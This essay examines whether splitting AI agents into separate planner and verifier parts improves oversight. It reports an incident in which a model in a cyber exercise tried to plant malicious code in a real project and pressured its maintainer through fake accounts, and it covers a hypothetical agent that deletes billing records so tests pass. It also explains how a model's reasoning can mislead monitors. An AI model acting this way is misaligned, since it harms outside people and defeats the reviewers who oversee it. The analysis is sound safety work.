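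Herd wrote that if nobody trains the agent further with reinforcement learning, nothing directly rewards it for deceiving the reviewer. Developers now routinely train agents end to end on whole tasks, which removes that premise. If a run is rewarded when its plan passes review and the tests succeed, a plan that conceals a harmful step can receive as much reward as one that conceals nothing. This doesn't show that such training usually produces deception, but operators can no longer rule it out using Herd's argument.

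Herd acknowledged that people would be tempted to weaken a review that uses too many resources or rejects too many plans. He also acknowledged that models have blind spots and don't always follow the reasoning they write down. He concluded that internal review wasn't reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised, so he wanted outside review as well.

### One harmful plan in two agents

Suppose one of the billing company's tests compares the refunds its code calculates with its records of refunds owed, and the test fails for 40 customers. Training rewarded the planner whenever the tests passed, and the planner learned to delete records that disagree with the code. If it deletes these customers' records, the test passes and the customers lose their refunds.

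The table shows what happens to this plan in an agent with a separate planner and a replaceable verifier, and then in a single trained model. The times are rough guesses for a small company.

| Step | Separate planner and verifier | Single trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans the deletion | A verifier that reads plans can reject it in seconds | The model may reject its own plan, but the harness receives no separate plan to check |
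| The agent tries to delete the records | The permission system can block the command in seconds | The same |
| The tests pass | A verifier that compares the records before and after can reject the work in minutes | The same |
| The company accepts the work | Customers may notice after several weeks | The same |
| An engineer looks for the cause | The stored plan shows within an hour that the planner ordered the deletion | The engineer has to reconstruct the decision from the transcript, which may take a day |
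| The company prevents a repeat | It can change the verifier that day and test another planner within a week | It can add a verifier that day, but only the developer can retrain the model, which may take weeks |

The agents differ less than one might expect. With either agent, the company can withhold permission to delete records and can compare the records before and after the work. A verifier that only runs the test suite would approve either agent's work. The separate verifier protects the company only if someone has thought to have it check the records or the plan.

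With separate parts, the company can stop the plan before anything happens and then remove the planner that wrote it. With a single model, a new check on deletions blocks this method, but the tendency behind it remains, and the model might next mark the 40 records as test data. The company can replace the whole model, but it then loses the old model's coding and checking abilities too.

In practice, people may notice a problem much later than either agent would allow. Willison quotes the *Incident Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, on agents that acted against real people and organisations from July 25 to 28, 2026. According to the report, AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers on July 28. The team therefore noticed the activity up to three days after it began, and from network traffic rather than the agents' own checking.

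### Asking the same weights separately

The most serious case in that incident let researchers test whether a model can judge an action it is about to take. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The model instead tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real harm.

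AISI (2026) published its investigation in October, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They started from the summary that the model used in place of its older history, as it stood just before the model submitted the code. They removed misleading wording that described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer had no connection with the exercise.

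The researchers gave the model each version of the summary and either let it continue for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the results of its actions, or asked it about the situation. The same weights therefore received the same information both as an agent with a task to finish and as a judge.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, where continuing includes preparing or attempting a harmful action as well as completing one. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs, which is far too often for an operator to rely on the instruction.

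Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued an attack even though they called it harmful when asked. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between what a model said and what it did in just three models, including Mythos 5.

This is the best evidence that an operator could gain something by calling the same weights as a separate critic. If a model can recognise an action as harmful but takes it anyway, a harness could ask the model about the action first and treat the answer as binding. In the billing case, it could ask whether deleting the 40 records would harm anyone, and block the deletion if the model answered yes. The operator wouldn't need to retrain the model or find a second one.

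But the critic would have to be asked early and given accurate information. Without the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually didn't recognise the harm. In the original incident, the model's summary called the people "personas", so a critic that relied on it might well have approved the attack. When the researchers repeated their questions after each turn of an attack, the model increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated, although most of the new evidence suggested otherwise. When they told it to investigate for itself, it never concluded that the maintainer was real.

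Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model reached conclusions that allowed it to finish its task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a person who uses Claude to write code would have the same file. A critic that reads such reasoning may accept it. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. This supports Afoud and Wu's rule that a judge should see the work and the specification but not the transcript.

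The experiment also suggests that replacing the critic could help. The other models in the main comparison consistently answered that the attack would harm a real person, even with few clarifications. Some of them would also have carried out the attack, so a model can be a useful critic even if it behaves badly as an agent.

However, the researchers never used a model's answer to veto an action, so the study doesn't show how many attacks a critic would have stopped or how much legitimate work it would have blocked. It also doesn't show that a critic would stay honest if a developer trained it together with the agent and rewarded both for finished tasks. The questions came with the agent's summary, so the researchers didn't test a reviewer that sees only the proposed action. All the tasks involved cybersecurity, and the follow-up runs were simulated.

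### Why separate parts may not be enough

Harmless parts can produce a harmful result together. One reader of Drexler's post compared this to a company that does damage although its employees are good people. In the billing agent, a planner might ask for a list of records that make the test fail. One executor returns the list, and another is told to remove the obsolete records on it. The verifier then confirms that the tests pass. Each part follows its instructions, and the only error is in the instruction to remove "obsolete" records.

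Restricting what each part sees makes this harder to detect. A judge that reads only one subtask can't be misled by the rest of the transcript, but it also can't see that the list came from a failing test rather than an archive. The company would need another check that compares the original request with everything the agent changed.

Operators can also configure the parts badly. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, as was standard in its cyber tests at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards used on Anthropic's generally released models and took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration mistake left the tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models towards more extreme methods.

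In four other incidents, an evaluation company told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the open internet. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these and similar incidents at other companies had different causes, but that nobody was monitoring the agents in any of them. An operator that makes such mistakes with one model might make more if it had four modules to configure.

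A developer, by contrast, can correct a single model for all its users. Suppose the planner deletes records in one repair in 1,000, and the billing company runs 20 repairs a day. The company would see one deletion about every 50 days and might take it for an accident. A developer with access to the records of 1,000 such companies would see 20 a day. If the developer removed the tendency, companies that had never noticed the problem would benefit too.

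Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows that a developer can search transcripts on a scale no operator could match. After its first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed an incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million, mostly from its own testing and training, and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. But the missed incident dated from January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, even though it had the transcripts.

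There is some evidence that developers can correct such behaviour. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. An operator that switched to the new model would have got this improvement without changing its harness. However, the newer Claude models recognised much more often that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

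The strongest reply to Drexler and Herd may be that an operator can still put a separate verifier after a trained agent. In AISI's incident, the maintainer served as this verifier, because the malicious code needed approval from someone outside the agent. The billing company could require every deletion to be approved by an employee or another developer's model, or to pass a test on the number of records. The operator would lose the early check on the plan but keep the one that prevents the harm, as long as the verifier runs before the deletion.

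### What operators lose and what developers take on

With a single trained model, an operator can still block a harmful result from outside the model, but can't remove the planner that caused it and keep everything else. Developers have to correct the cause by finding the harmful tendency, retraining the model, and checking that the correction hasn't damaged something else, since even narrow training can have broad effects. They also have to tell operators what has changed. Developers would have to retrain a separate planner too, but the operator could replace it without waiting for them.

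Because of this division, the organisation that sees the harm can't correct its cause. The billing company knows that 40 refunds are missing, but the developer doesn't see the company's records and may have little reason to hurry if only one company has complained. The billing company has to send the developer enough of the transcript to reproduce the failure, which may mean sharing its customers' data.

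Operators may also assume that the developer has already dealt with a risk. AISI hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people outside the exercise. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The billing company could make the same mistake by giving an agent permission to delete records because it expects a well-trained model to know when not to.

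After the incident, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, and the two groups discussed their findings. AISI also gave METR, an independent evaluator, access for its own review. AISI could run experiments on the model's behaviour, but it lacked the information about training it needed to confirm its explanation. An ordinary company would probably get much less help from a developer, so it has more reason to keep a verifier it can change without the developer's help.
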